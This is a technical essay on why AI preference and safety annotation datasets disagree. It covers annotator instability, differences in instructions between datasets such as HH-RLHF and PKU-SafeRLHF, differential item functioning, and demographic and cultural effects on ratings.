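Annotators repeat their own decisions much more often on tasks with firm rules. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin made the same decision about recurring phrases at least 99% of the time.

Labels from AI models need the same check. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models changed about 14% of their verdicts on pairs of responses when asked again. These changes were concentrated in a few questions. The median rate across questions was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but the rate was around 50% on the worst questions.

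### The most that random noise can do

Random instability makes a preference model look worse, but it can't easily make the model look as if it contradicts people. Let $e$ be the model's error against the second group's settled preferences, and let each label be flipped with probability $f$. The model disagrees with a label if it is wrong and the label is accurate, or if it is right and the label is flipped. Its measured error is therefore

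$$e(1-f) + (1-e)f = e + f - 2ef$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $f = 0.3$, the measured error is 0.38. The gap between this error and one half is

$$\tfrac12 - (e+f-2ef) = 2\left(\tfrac12-e\right)\left(\tfrac12-f\right)$$

which is positive whenever $e$ and $f$ are both below one half. Symmetric noise can push the error towards 50% but never past it. Noise in the training labels has a similar effect, as the label-swapping experiment by Shen and colleagues showed.

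A measured error of 60%, like the one on borderline requests in the earlier worked example, must therefore have a systematic cause. Noise of this kind makes the conflict look smaller than it is. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a measured error of 60% implies that the model is wrong about 67% of settled preferences.

This argument depends on labels flipping equally often whether the model is right or wrong. If a model is wrong on 40% of comparisons, where the labels never flip, and right on the other 60%, where they flip 40% of the time, the measured error is $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 64\%$. The opposite pattern, with labels flipping more often where the model is wrong, is more likely, since people waver most on close calls and models probably make more mistakes there too.

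### Instability that leans one way

Unstable answers can also lean in one direction, and then they can imitate a difference in values. Suppose that among people who have an opinion, 80% favour a refusal in both groups. People without an opinion pick the more permissive response 80% of the time, perhaps because it is longer. They make up 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. The share of labels that favour the refusal is

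$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 44\%$$

A model that predicts the refusal is wrong 26% of the time in the first group and 56% of the time in the second, even though the people with an opinion split 80–20 in both groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues report a lean of this kind in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much within a theme as in a random set, and a lower ratio means the annotator rated similar prompts more consistently. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average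 harm rating was −0.65. According to the paper, removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That percentage is hard to reconcile with the simulated majority votes among five annotators in the paper's appendix. There were 17 flips across 150 prompts (11.3%) when the votes came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together the two counts make 18.7%, so the published figure may include both.

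A bigger difficulty is that this ratio compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt about 90 and every business question about 10 has a ratio close to 0. Another annotator, who judges each prompt on its details and uses the whole scale within both themes, has a ratio close to 1. Either of them might give the same ratings a month later. The prompts within a theme are also meant to differ, because Li and colleagues selected prompts from across the range of harm. Annotators who save high scores for the worst prompts in each theme will tend to have a lower average and a higher ratio. The link with lenient ratings may therefore reflect a different standard of harm, which is closer to a difference in values than to instability.

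Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement in PluriHarms as meaningful. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. But annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Repeated prompts would have helped show how much of the remaining variance came from unstable judgements.

Even repeating the same comparisons may not reveal an annotator's constant bias towards one kind of response. Someone with no opinion who picks the permissive response 80% of the time matches their own earlier answer in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases, the same rate as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. This person's answers also change equally often in each direction, from permissive to strict in 16% of cases and from strict to permissive in another 16%. A better test is to include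 some requests so dangerous that nearly everyone with an opinion would favour a refusal. Annotators who pick the permissive response out of habit will often do so there too.

### Changes in the annotator's state

Changes that go mostly in one direction suggest a shift between the two sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying, and 80 items appeared twice without their knowledge. One annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which is as balanced as seven changes can be. The other changed only two, which is too few to test for a shift, because a standard test needs at least six changes, all in one direction, to reach significance at the usual 5% level. However, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in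 one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for shifts caused by working conditions. They suspect that annotators under sustained strain, such as from reading disturbing material, start to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of labels come from annotators in that state, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick such a reply, the overall preference rate for those replies rises by $0.20 \times 15 = 3$ points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove the shift.

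So far this is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrations. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain alters preference labels. Testing their most direct prediction, that the taste for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, requires companies' private records. They have planned but not run a pilot study that would measure the emotional style of three versions of one public model. It couldn't reveal much about human annotators, because the preference ratings newly collected for that model came from GPT-4o. A shift of 3 points would explain only a small part of a 30-point gap between datasets.

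### Errors, noise models and the cost of asking twice

A label can be unstable without being wrong. Xu and colleagues reserve "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, and treat other variation as legitimate. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. They concede that the two are still hard to tell apart reliably, and that annotators' written reasons help only partly. The same problem arises when one person labels the same material twice. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but changed the labels in a regular pattern, which looks more like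 a new reading than carelessness.

A preference model can allow for unstable labels by including a separate reliability for each annotator or extra noise for difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that a non-attitude and a framing effect call for different treatment, not just different amounts of noise. These models are also limited when each person labels a comparison only once. In the example above, the second group's 44% could come from people without opinions or from a group in which 56% firmly prefer the permissive response. Both explanations fit that rate equally well, so a richer model could separate them only by building in an assumption. Such models become much more useful once some people have answered twice.

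The other common objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task at $0.50 per label adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. Meeting that recommendation is cheap when a few people do most of the labelling, as in HH-RLHF. PRISM's participants each judged fewer than 20 sets of replies on average, so repeating 5% would give about one repeat per person, well short of the recommendation.

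Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 6% chance of matching at least 14 times, and someone with 68% consistency matches 13.6 times on average. But 500 repeats across a group measure its average consistency to within about four percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few people supply most of them. That is usually enough for comparing two datasets. Measuring the group also avoids having to screen out unreliable people in advance, which would be hard, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted their measure of inconsistency.

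For most existing datasets, collecting repeat judgements would require going back to the original annotators. *PRISM-X* shows this can be done, since about a third of PRISM's participants took part again after two years. But they judged new conversations, so the study did not test whether they would still make the choices recorded in PRISM.

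## Checking whether annotators were asked the same question

Annotators with stable judgements can still contradict each other if they answered different questions. This probably explains much of the conflict between Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The two tasks shared a workforce, and Bai and colleagues frequently invited crowdworkers to move from the harmlessness task to the helpfulness one. Those workers presumably kept their values when they switched, but they had a different kind of conversation and answered a different question about it. Preference models trained on a mixture of both sets could do well on both, perhaps because the prompt usually shows which standard applies.

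A developer can look for this cause without training a model, by putting the two datasets' instructions side by side.

### What four datasets asked

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that workers on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were told to "make the AI behave badly" and given a brief list of example topics but little other guidance. They picked the more harmful reply, and the dataset records the other as the winner, so the winner is less harmful but not necessarily good. For example, if one reply contains a detailed plan for a bank robbery and the other a vague plan, the vague plan counts as the winner.

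The workers' choices also steered the conversations. Bai and colleagues note that helpfulness conversations improve as they go on, while harmlessness conversations get worse. They wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but think this pattern is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain that a response counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 19 harm categories. The helpfulness label depends only on quality, clarity and relevance, while the safety label always ranks a safe response above an unsafe one. A clear recipe for a bomb can therefore be labelled more helpful than a refusal, even though the refusal must be labelled safer. Another version of the dataset has one overall label, so a researcher who finds that PKU-SafeRLHF conflicts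 with another dataset has to check which PKU-SafeRLHF label was used.

Nvidia's HelpSteer3 has much more detailed guidelines, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) includes in full. Annotators skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. For other requests, they rate the responses on several scales and then compare them, giving priority to overall helpfulness, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. An unwarranted refusal counts against correctness. If two responses seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one.

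The table adds Chatbot Arena, whose voters judge replies to their own prompts.

| Dataset and label | Question | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Which reply is more helpful and honest? | Mostly the worker's own |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Which reply is more harmful? | Mostly the worker's own |
| Chatbot Arena | Which reply is better? | The voter's own |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Which response addresses the prompt better? | Quality, clarity and relevance |
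| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | Which response is safer? | 19 harm categories |
| HelpSteer3 | Which response is better, and by how much? | Ranked criteria and a rule for ties |

These differences can make two datasets conflict even when their annotators have the same tastes. Suppose neither Arena's voters nor HelpSteer3's annotators care about length. When two responses seem equally good, Arena's voters click "tie" and HelpSteer3's annotators pick the shorter one, as instructed. A preference model trained on HelpSteer3 could then learn a mild preference for brevity that none of the annotators hold.

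Annotators' incentives differ as well. Wang and colleagues used contractors, screened out poor performers, and discarded outlying labels. A contractor who wants to keep the work has a reason to follow the guidelines, whereas an Arena volunteer loses nothing by voting on a whim.

Even annotators in one project may apply its guidelines differently. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, science and coding comparisons, who mostly gave clear verdicts. Translated managed the annotators for the multilingual comparisons, whose verdicts clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Annotators mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their written reasons for coding choices, compared with 31.3% for general requests. The team thinks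 this is probably because the coding guidelines asked whether the code had enough comments.

### Personal views and prescribed standards

Under some guidelines, annotators give their own view, and under others they apply someone else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches *descriptive* and *prescriptive*. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many dataset creators do not commit to either approach, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels neither capture a range of beliefs in an interpretable way nor reflect one belief consistently.

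One experiment tested the effect of instructions by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgement with only a short definition.

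Pairs of annotators in the personal-view group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines. The noise-ceiling formula gives a best possible accuracy on one person's labels of between 74% and 85% for the personal-view group and between 94% and 97% for the detailed-guidelines group. Both groups labeled the same posts and were randomly assigned, so the instructions caused the gap. A low ceiling on descriptive labels may therefore reflect differing beliefs rather than careless work.

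The control group agreed only 72.5% of the time, and the posts it disagreed on were not systematically different from those the personal-view group disagreed on. People who get an official-sounding question without detailed rules seem to fall back on their own views. This somewhat supports Coyne's reading of HH-RLHF as evidence from the annotators. However, the experiment used single posts on one topic, so the result may not apply to comparisons between chatbot replies.

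If one dataset is descriptive and the other prescriptive, a gap between them is mostly a difference between people's views and a policy. Some personal judgement still gets into the prescriptive labels, because no guidelines cover every case.

### What instructions and prompts leave open

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies why annotators disagree under the same instructions. Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence that error causes only a minority of disagreements. The paper covers MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3 with about 12,000 comparisons and three to five annotators each. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the paper treats the difference between two responses' scores as a preference.

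The team counted a comparison as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The team then read samples of these comparisons and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
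|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
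| Errors | Mistakes and degenerate outputs | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a comparison can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Underspecified requests and response style make up 63% of the causes recorded for MultiPref and 80% of those for HelpSteer2. In one underspecified request, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators could reasonably prefer either.

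The percentages are rough. The team developed the categories on 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled another 50 from each. They agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6).

The categories also don't show whether a disagreement comes from people's tastes or from their guesses about the task. Two annotators may both like short answers but disagree about length because one assumes that the user wants detail. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to individual tastes, but a sentence about length in the guidelines could remove some of it. If two developers gave opposite instructions about length, the scattered disagreement inside each dataset would become a systematic conflict between the datasets.

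High published agreement does not show that annotators understood the question the same way. HelpSteer3's annotators have a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of 0.890. But Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most on each comparison, and dropped the comparison if those still differed by more than two points. When Zhang and colleagues used all of HelpSteer2's annotations, the weighted kappa was only 0.389.

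A preference model's confident predictions are also weak evidence that annotators used the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one response about as strongly where annotators disagreed as where they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

### When principles conflict or give no answer

Buyl and colleagues examine the same freedom of judgement from the side of written principles. They took 21 principles from a public consultation on chatbot behaviour, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each comparison, they had GPT-4o decide which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did. Every comparison then falls into one of three cases:

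- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- *Conflict*: at least two principles favour different responses.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response.

Choosing between a bomb recipe and a refusal would be a conflict between "be helpful" and "avoid harm", while two equally polite greetings would be a case of indifference. Conflicts made up 15 to 20% of comparisons in the test data from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

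Principles alone cannot decide cases where they conflict or favour neither response. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that the judgement that decides these cases may come from instructions, tie-breaking rules or the way developers combine labels, and that nobody can recover it from the labels alone.

In cases of consensus, HH-RLHF's labels still contradicted the principles 28.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF's overall label. Buyl and colleagues call this the arbitrariness of the annotators' discretion. That term seems too strong for HH-RLHF, because a single principle is enough for a consensus. If that principle was "be helpful", a worker asked to pick the more harmful reply could contradict the consensus by following the instructions. PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness labels also contradicted the consensus more often than its safety labels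 did (20.0% against 14.0%), although the principles and responses were the same.

The team then used the conflicts to estimate annotators' priorities. For each pair of principles, they counted how often the label sided with one over the other, and fitted a priority score $w$ to each principle so that

$$P(\text{label sides with } c \text{ over } c') \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect from annotators judging harm.

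Buyl and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings of principles as, roughly, the share of pairs the rankings put in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings and averages 50% for random ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking from the overall labels was 25.6% away from the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% away from the safety ranking. Some of that distance is probably noise, since even reward models trained on the overall labels produced rankings about 16% away from the ranking from those labels. The rest suggests that annotators' apparent priorities depend on the question they were asked.

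Results from language models provide a similar hint. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 which response was better, its ranking of principles was 16.1% away from PKU-SafeRLHF's overall labels but 52.8% away from HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also closer to PKU-SafeRLHF. The harmlessness workers had answered a narrower question than the models, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators.

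All of these results depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. GPT-4o's own choices contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time. Buyl and colleagues attribute this to its use as both judge of the principles and annotator.

### Stating the missing criterion

A developer can try to remove the ambiguity by giving a preference model the criterion along with the comparison. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, calls this context-aware preference modelling. For example, the preferred answer to why the sky is blue would depend on whether the context was "be scientific" or "explain like I'm five".

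They split a model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in score between two responses under the annotator's criterion $c$. Let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate under that criterion and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ its estimate under the criterion it assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

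Suppose annotators judge safety and rate a refusal 2 points above the other response. The model isn't told the criterion, so it scores helpfulness and puts the refusal 1 point behind. If told to judge safety, it would put the refusal 1.5 points ahead. Its total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging safety and 2.5 from using the wrong criterion. Stating the criterion would remove the 2.5.

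To test whether models use such information, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. Without context, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 51.0% of the time, about as often as guessing. With context, its accuracy rose to 86.7%, and a version trained to use context reached 98.5%. The examples were designed to be easy once the context is known. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, adding context raised the original model's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.9%. That gain is evidence of a missing criterion only if the added context gave no hint of which response had won.

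The same approach could help with a conflict between two datasets. A developer could add each dataset's instructions to its comparisons and check whether a context-aware model still contradicts the labels. If the contradiction disappears, different instructions are a plausible cause. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the instructions.

When nobody recorded the instructions, a developer might try to infer them from the labels. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user. But a profile inferred from a dataset's labels would mix the instructions with the annotators' own values.

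### Strict groups and different readings

Even with identical instructions, two groups may read particular requests differently. Psychologists and test designers face a similar problem when they compare groups on a questionnaire or exam. They want *measurement invariance*, meaning that a question works the same way for every group. If people with the same level of the underlying trait answer a question differently depending on their group, the question shows *differential item functioning*. A difference in the groups' average answers does not establish differential item functioning, because the groups may differ in the trait itself.

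These methods could be transferred to preference data. As a hypothetical example, let each item be a comparison between a refusal and a compliant reply, and let the trait be an annotator's general strictness. For annotator $i$ in the second group and comparison $j$, a simple model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j\theta_i + d_j + \delta_j$$

$p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ chooses the refusal in comparison $j$, $\theta_i$ is the annotator's strictness, $a_j$ is how much strictness affects the choice, and $d_j$ is the comparison's general pull toward refusal. The item difference $\delta_j$ is how much more the second group leans toward refusal than equally strict members of the first group, for whom $\delta_j$ is zero.

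Now raise the strictness of everyone in the second group by $c$ and lower each item difference by $a_jc$. The right-hand side becomes

$$a_j(\theta_i + c) + d_j + (\delta_j - a_jc) = a_j\theta_i + d_j + \delta_j$$

Every probability stays the same, so we cannot tell from the labels whether the second group is stricter or reads the comparisons differently. Collecting more labels on the same comparisons would not help.

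The usual solution is to put the answers on a common scale using an *anchor item*, which researchers assume works the same way in both groups. Fixing that item's difference at zero leaves only one possible value of $c$. But if the assumption is wrong, the estimates for the other items can be wrong too. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items, all with $a_j = 1$, whose true differences are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor, the estimated differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the second group's estimated average on the trait rises by 0.8.

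To apply this to refusals, suppose the groups are equally strict and a typical member of the first group chooses the refusal half the time on each comparison. The last two comparisons are medical questions, for which the second group's guidelines favour sending the user to a doctor.

| Comparison | Typical refusal rate, group 2 | True item difference | Item difference with comparison 5 as anchor |
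|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.8 | 0 |

Both sets of differences fit the refusal rates exactly. With the wrong anchor, the researcher would conclude that the second group is stricter in general but unusually lenient on the first four comparisons, and would mistake a rule about medical questions for a broad difference in values.

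The researcher can still learn something from a bad anchor. The gap between comparisons 5 and 1 is 0.8 in both columns, so the researcher can tell that at least one of them works differently in the two groups, but not which one from the gap alone.

With a single item, there is no gap to examine. In *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, Padgett (2026) studied one survey question about happiness and found that Indonesians tended to give higher answers. They may be happier, or they may tend to give higher answers to such questions. Similarly, we cannot tell from a dataset's overall refusal rate whether its annotators are strict or were following a rule.

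### Choosing anchors for preference data

Good anchors for a strictness scale would be comparisons that both groups read the same way and that neither group's guidelines treat specially. To find them, a developer could start by excluding every topic where the guidelines differ, then interview a few annotators from each group about how they understood the remaining requests.

Annotators' answers to the anchors must also depend on how strict they are. A comparison between a correct sum and an incorrect one probably works the same way in both groups, but it measures attention rather than strictness. A request so dangerous that everyone favours a refusal is not very useful either, because strict and lenient annotators give the same answer.

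Statistical methods can help find anchors, but they bring their own assumptions. One method chooses the shift $c$ that minimizes the total size of the item differences. When all $a_j$ equal 1, this shift is the median item difference. In the five-item example the median is 0, so the method finds the correct shift. If the third comparison were also a medical question with a difference of 0.6, the median would be 0.6. The method would then attribute 0.6 to strictness and report differences of −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0 and 0.2. It works here only when most comparisons function the same way in both groups.

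Other procedures start with a provisional set of anchors, remove the items that seem to differ, and repeat until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that the final set can still be wrong. Using fewer anchors lowers the risk of including a bad one but makes the comparison less precise. A developer can repeat the analysis with several plausible sets and report which conclusions change.

These comparisons cannot detect an instruction that affects all of them equally, whichever ones are chosen. If the second group's guidelines raise every item difference by 0.8, the model fits perfectly with a group that is 0.8 stricter and no item-specific differences. Separating the effect of the instruction from the group's own strictness would require giving both groups the same instructions.

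### When a flagged comparison reflects a value

Suppose the anchors are sound and the analysis flags the two medical comparisons. Differential item functioning shows only that equally strict people in the two groups answered differently, not why they did, so the flag alone is not enough reason to discard the comparisons as faulty.

One possible reason that medical comparisons seem to work differently in two groups is that the scale measures only strictness. Annotators' choices on medical questions may also depend on how much they care about patients making their own decisions, and two groups that are equally strict on average could differ on this. If the model included both values, the comparisons would work the same way in both groups. Removing them would therefore discard evidence of a real disagreement.

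Wallin and Huang recommend reviewing an item's content and interviewing respondents before deciding what to do with it. For preference data, that would include checking the guidelines for a rule about medical questions and reading annotators' written reasons where they exist. Annotators citing the rule would suggest that the instructions explain the difference, while annotators citing a patient's right to decide would suggest that values do. A developer could also add comparisons about autonomy outside medicine, such as requests about risky sports, and fit a model with both traits. If the difference on medical questions disappears among people who match on both, the missing value, autonomy, is a plausible explanation. Response times are less informative, because someone who answers quickly may find the question easy or may have stopped reading.

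## Checking whether different people were asked

Even when all annotators understand the question the same way, two datasets can conflict because their annotators were different mixes of people (a composition effect). A developer who knows who the annotators were can measure this effect by reweighting one dataset to match the other's mix.

### Matching the mix of annotators

Suppose two datasets contain the same comparisons between a refusal and a compliant reply, and every annotator belongs to one of two groups.

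| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators in group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 1 members who prefer the refusal | 70% | 60% |
| Group 2 members who prefer the refusal | 40% | 30% |
| All annotators who prefer the refusal | 64% | 36% |

To reweight B to A's mix, we keep B's preference rates and use A's shares:

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.54$$

The rate in B rises from 36% to 54%. So 18 of the 28 points between the datasets are a composition effect, and 10 remain.

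Write $w(g)$ for the share of annotators in group $g$ and $p(g)$ for that group's preference rate. The general formula is

$$p_A - p_B = \underbrace{\sum_g \left[w_A(g)-w_B(g)\right]p_B(g)}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_A(g)\left[p_A(g)-p_B(g)\right]}_{\text{difference within groups}}$$

With two groups, the composition effect is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in rates, which here is $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ points. It can't be larger than the difference in rates.

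Reweighting A to B's mix instead gives 46% and the same split of 18 and 10, because the groups are 30 points apart in both datasets. If the gap between groups differed across datasets, the two directions of reweighting would give different splits, and a developer should report both.

The 18 points may still reflect a difference in values between the groups, and the remaining 10 could come from different instructions or from differences between people that the two groups don't capture.

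Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Each member of group 1 in dataset B has a weight of 4, and each member of group 2 has a weight of 1/4. If each annotator gives one label, 100 annotators with these weights provide about as much precision as 31 with equal weights.

### Groups that rated the same items

The more groups of people differ when they judge the same material, the larger composition effects can be. Most studies of these differences use safety ratings of single items instead of choices between two responses.

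In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the DICES data, in which 252 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, and 60 to 104 raters judged each one. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

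To look for patterns across all the conversations, the team used a *multilevel model*. In simplified form, the tendency of rater $i$ to call conversation $j$ unsafe is

$$\alpha + u_i + v_j + \beta^\top x_i$$

Here $x_i$ lists the rater's demographic attributes and $\beta$ holds their effects. The term $u_i$ is how strict the rater is beyond what those attributes predict, and $v_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to everyone. Without $u_i$ and $v_j$, a few strict raters or shocking conversations could look like a difference between groups.

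In a version of the model with no interactions between attributes, South Asian raters' estimated odds of giving a less safe rating were 3.1 times those of White raters (95% interval 2.2 to 4.4), while East Asian raters' odds were about half those of White raters. The model has no separate term for country, so the South Asian estimate may partly reflect living in India. Younger raters called conversations unsafe more often than older raters did, but not in every case. In the lynching example, 55% of Generation Z raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 67% of raters from Generation X or older.

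Homan and colleagues preferred a second version, which lets the effect of race vary with gender, age and education. They conclude that race matters little by itself but a lot in combination with other attributes. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report problems, and East Asian women were less likely. This conflicts with the simpler model less than it seems to, because once a model includes interactions, its basic coefficient for race describes only a reference group, here mostly men in the first phase of data collection.

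In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) balanced their raters much more carefully for DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale. The table gives the probability that a rater from one group gave a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

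| Groups compared | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Black over White | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Ages 18–27 over 44 and above | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. They also shrink when people estimate how others would react, so part of a measured difference between groups depends on which question is asked. The team chose the images because an earlier set of trained raters had disagreed about them, so the results may not apply to ordinary material.

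Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. Most groups scored close to 1, so their members agreed with each other about as much as with outsiders. The highest score was about 1.4, for Black raters aged 18 to 27.

### Differences between cultures

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tested whether culture matters beyond demographics. They sorted raters' countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and fitted multilevel models to eight datasets, including DIVE and part of DICES.

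Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics significantly improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, but the improvements were modest. On average, demographics alone explained 5.25% of the variance of $u_i$, the differences in strictness between raters, and cultural zones alone explained 5.08%.

Measuring only overall strictness can miss disagreements about particular items, because two cultures may be equally strict but object to different things. To look for such disagreements, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. One example is a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional,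 self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets, but some of these are probably false alarms. The method needs only three raters per quadrant, and it flags an item when the estimated probability of this pattern exceeds 50%. If three raters from each of two quadrants judged an item, and each had a 50% chance of calling it unsafe, the method would still flag the item about 22% of the time. More raters would not help when opinion is evenly split in both quadrants. With a threshold of 70%, the share of flagged items falls to about 3%.

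Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants from 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. But each participant rated replies to their own prompts, so the groups never judged the same items. If Brazilians in PRISM rate replies more harshly than Germans do, they may simply have asked about more difficult subjects.

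It is also hard to infer preferences between responses from safety ratings. If one person rates every response one point more harmful than another person does, both will still pick the same response from each pair. The group differences in these studies affect comparisons only if the gap between groups is larger for some responses than for others.

### Group averages and individual choices

Two studies found that giving a model a person's demographic details improves its predictions of that person's labels very little. One might expect a larger improvement if groups differ reliably.

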